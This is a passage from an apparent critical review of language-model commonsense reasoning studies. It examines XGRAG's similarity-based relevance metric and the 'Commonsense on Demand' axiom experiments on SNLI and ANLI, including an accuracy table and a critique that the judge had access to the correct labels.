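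The definition of relevance is a bigger concern. An entity or triple counts as relevant if it is similar in meaning to the model's own answer, and no person judged whether it was relevant. When the answer is that two characters set off to wash clothes, the entity "Clothes" qualifies. But a fact can matter without resembling the answer. The rule that bad food makes Dotty sick may help a model choose the phone call, though it has nothing to do with phones or friends. A high F1 therefore shows that the items whose removal changes the answer tend to resemble it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that using similarity may introduce bias, and suggest human ratings for future work.

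The removals are better evidence than this evaluation because they directly measure whether the answer depends on a fact. The synonyms could be a good control for the removals. If replacing an entity with a synonym changes the answer, XGRAG treats this as a sign that the entity is important, but the synonym keeps the meaning and changes only the word, so the model may be matching words.

### Do rules in the prompt improve the answers?

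*αNLI* leaves strong models little room to improve, but other tasks leave more. *Commonsense on Demand* (Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr, 2025) uses two datasets, SNLI and the harder ANLI. In both, a model decides whether a text implies a statement, contradicts it, or does neither. In one SNLI example, the text describes a woman with a very big grin, and the statement is that she has been shot. A useful rule, which Jayaweera and colleagues call an axiom, is that people who have been shot usually show signs of injury or distress.

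Each model wrote one axiom per question and then answered with the axiom in the prompt. Claude-3.5-Sonnet rated each axiom's helpfulness from 1 to 10, and axioms rated at least 9 counted as correct. On SNLI, 64% of the axioms from gpt-oss-120b passed, compared with 44% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On ANLI, the figures were 57% and 38%. The paper calls this measure factuality, but Claude-3.5-Sonnet rated helpfulness, so a true axiom that didn't help would count as wrong.

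The table shows the models' accuracy without axioms, with every axiom, and with only the axioms that the judge rated highly. In the last case, the system uses the answer given with the axiom if the rating is high enough, and otherwise uses the answer given without it.

| Dataset and model | No axioms | All axioms | Selected axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, Llama-3.1-70B | 69.53% | 65.94% | 73.41% |
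| SNLI, gpt-oss-120b | 76.84% | 79.17% | 85.34% |
| ANLI, Llama-3.1-70B | 63.25% | 63.84% | 67.12% |
| ANLI, gpt-oss-120b | 68.61% | 66.77% | 73.46% |

Adding every axiom helped in only two of the four cases. Selecting them raised accuracy in all four, by 3.87 to 8.5 percentage points.

However, the judge had the correct label when it rated the axioms. An axiom that pointed towards that label would look more helpful, so the rating could reveal which of the two answers was right. Suppose the two answers differ on 20% of questions and each is right in half of those cases. A judge that picked the right one 70% of the time would raise accuracy by four percentage points, even if the axioms contained no useful knowledge. Jayaweera and colleagues present the rating as a stand-in for an oracle and accept that such a signal is usually unavailable in practice. The gains are therefore closer to an upper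 limit than to what a user could expect. Rating the axioms again without the label would show how much of the gain remains.

With all the axioms, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on SNLI rose from 48% to 69% for contradictions but fell from 96% to 74% when the right answer was "neither". An axiom written to connect two texts seems to make the model more likely to find a connection. For example, one text describes a woman helping a girl with an experiment, and the model must judge the statement that a mother is helping her child. The axiom that a mother is typically a woman who helps her child led the model to accept the statement, although nothing in the text indicates that the woman is the girl's mother.

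The prompt without an axiom also required a one-sentence explanation and defined the labels slightly differently, so some of the change could come from the wording. A better comparison would keep the rest of the prompt the same and replace each axiom with one written for a different question.

Such a swap would show whether the content of an axiom matters, but not whether the model learned anything from it. The same model wrote the axiom and answered the question, so it already had the knowledge in some form. Writing the axiom down may only have helped the model apply that knowledge to the question, much as written reasoning can. A test of whether a model can use a rule it doesn't already have needs a rule that the model didn't write.
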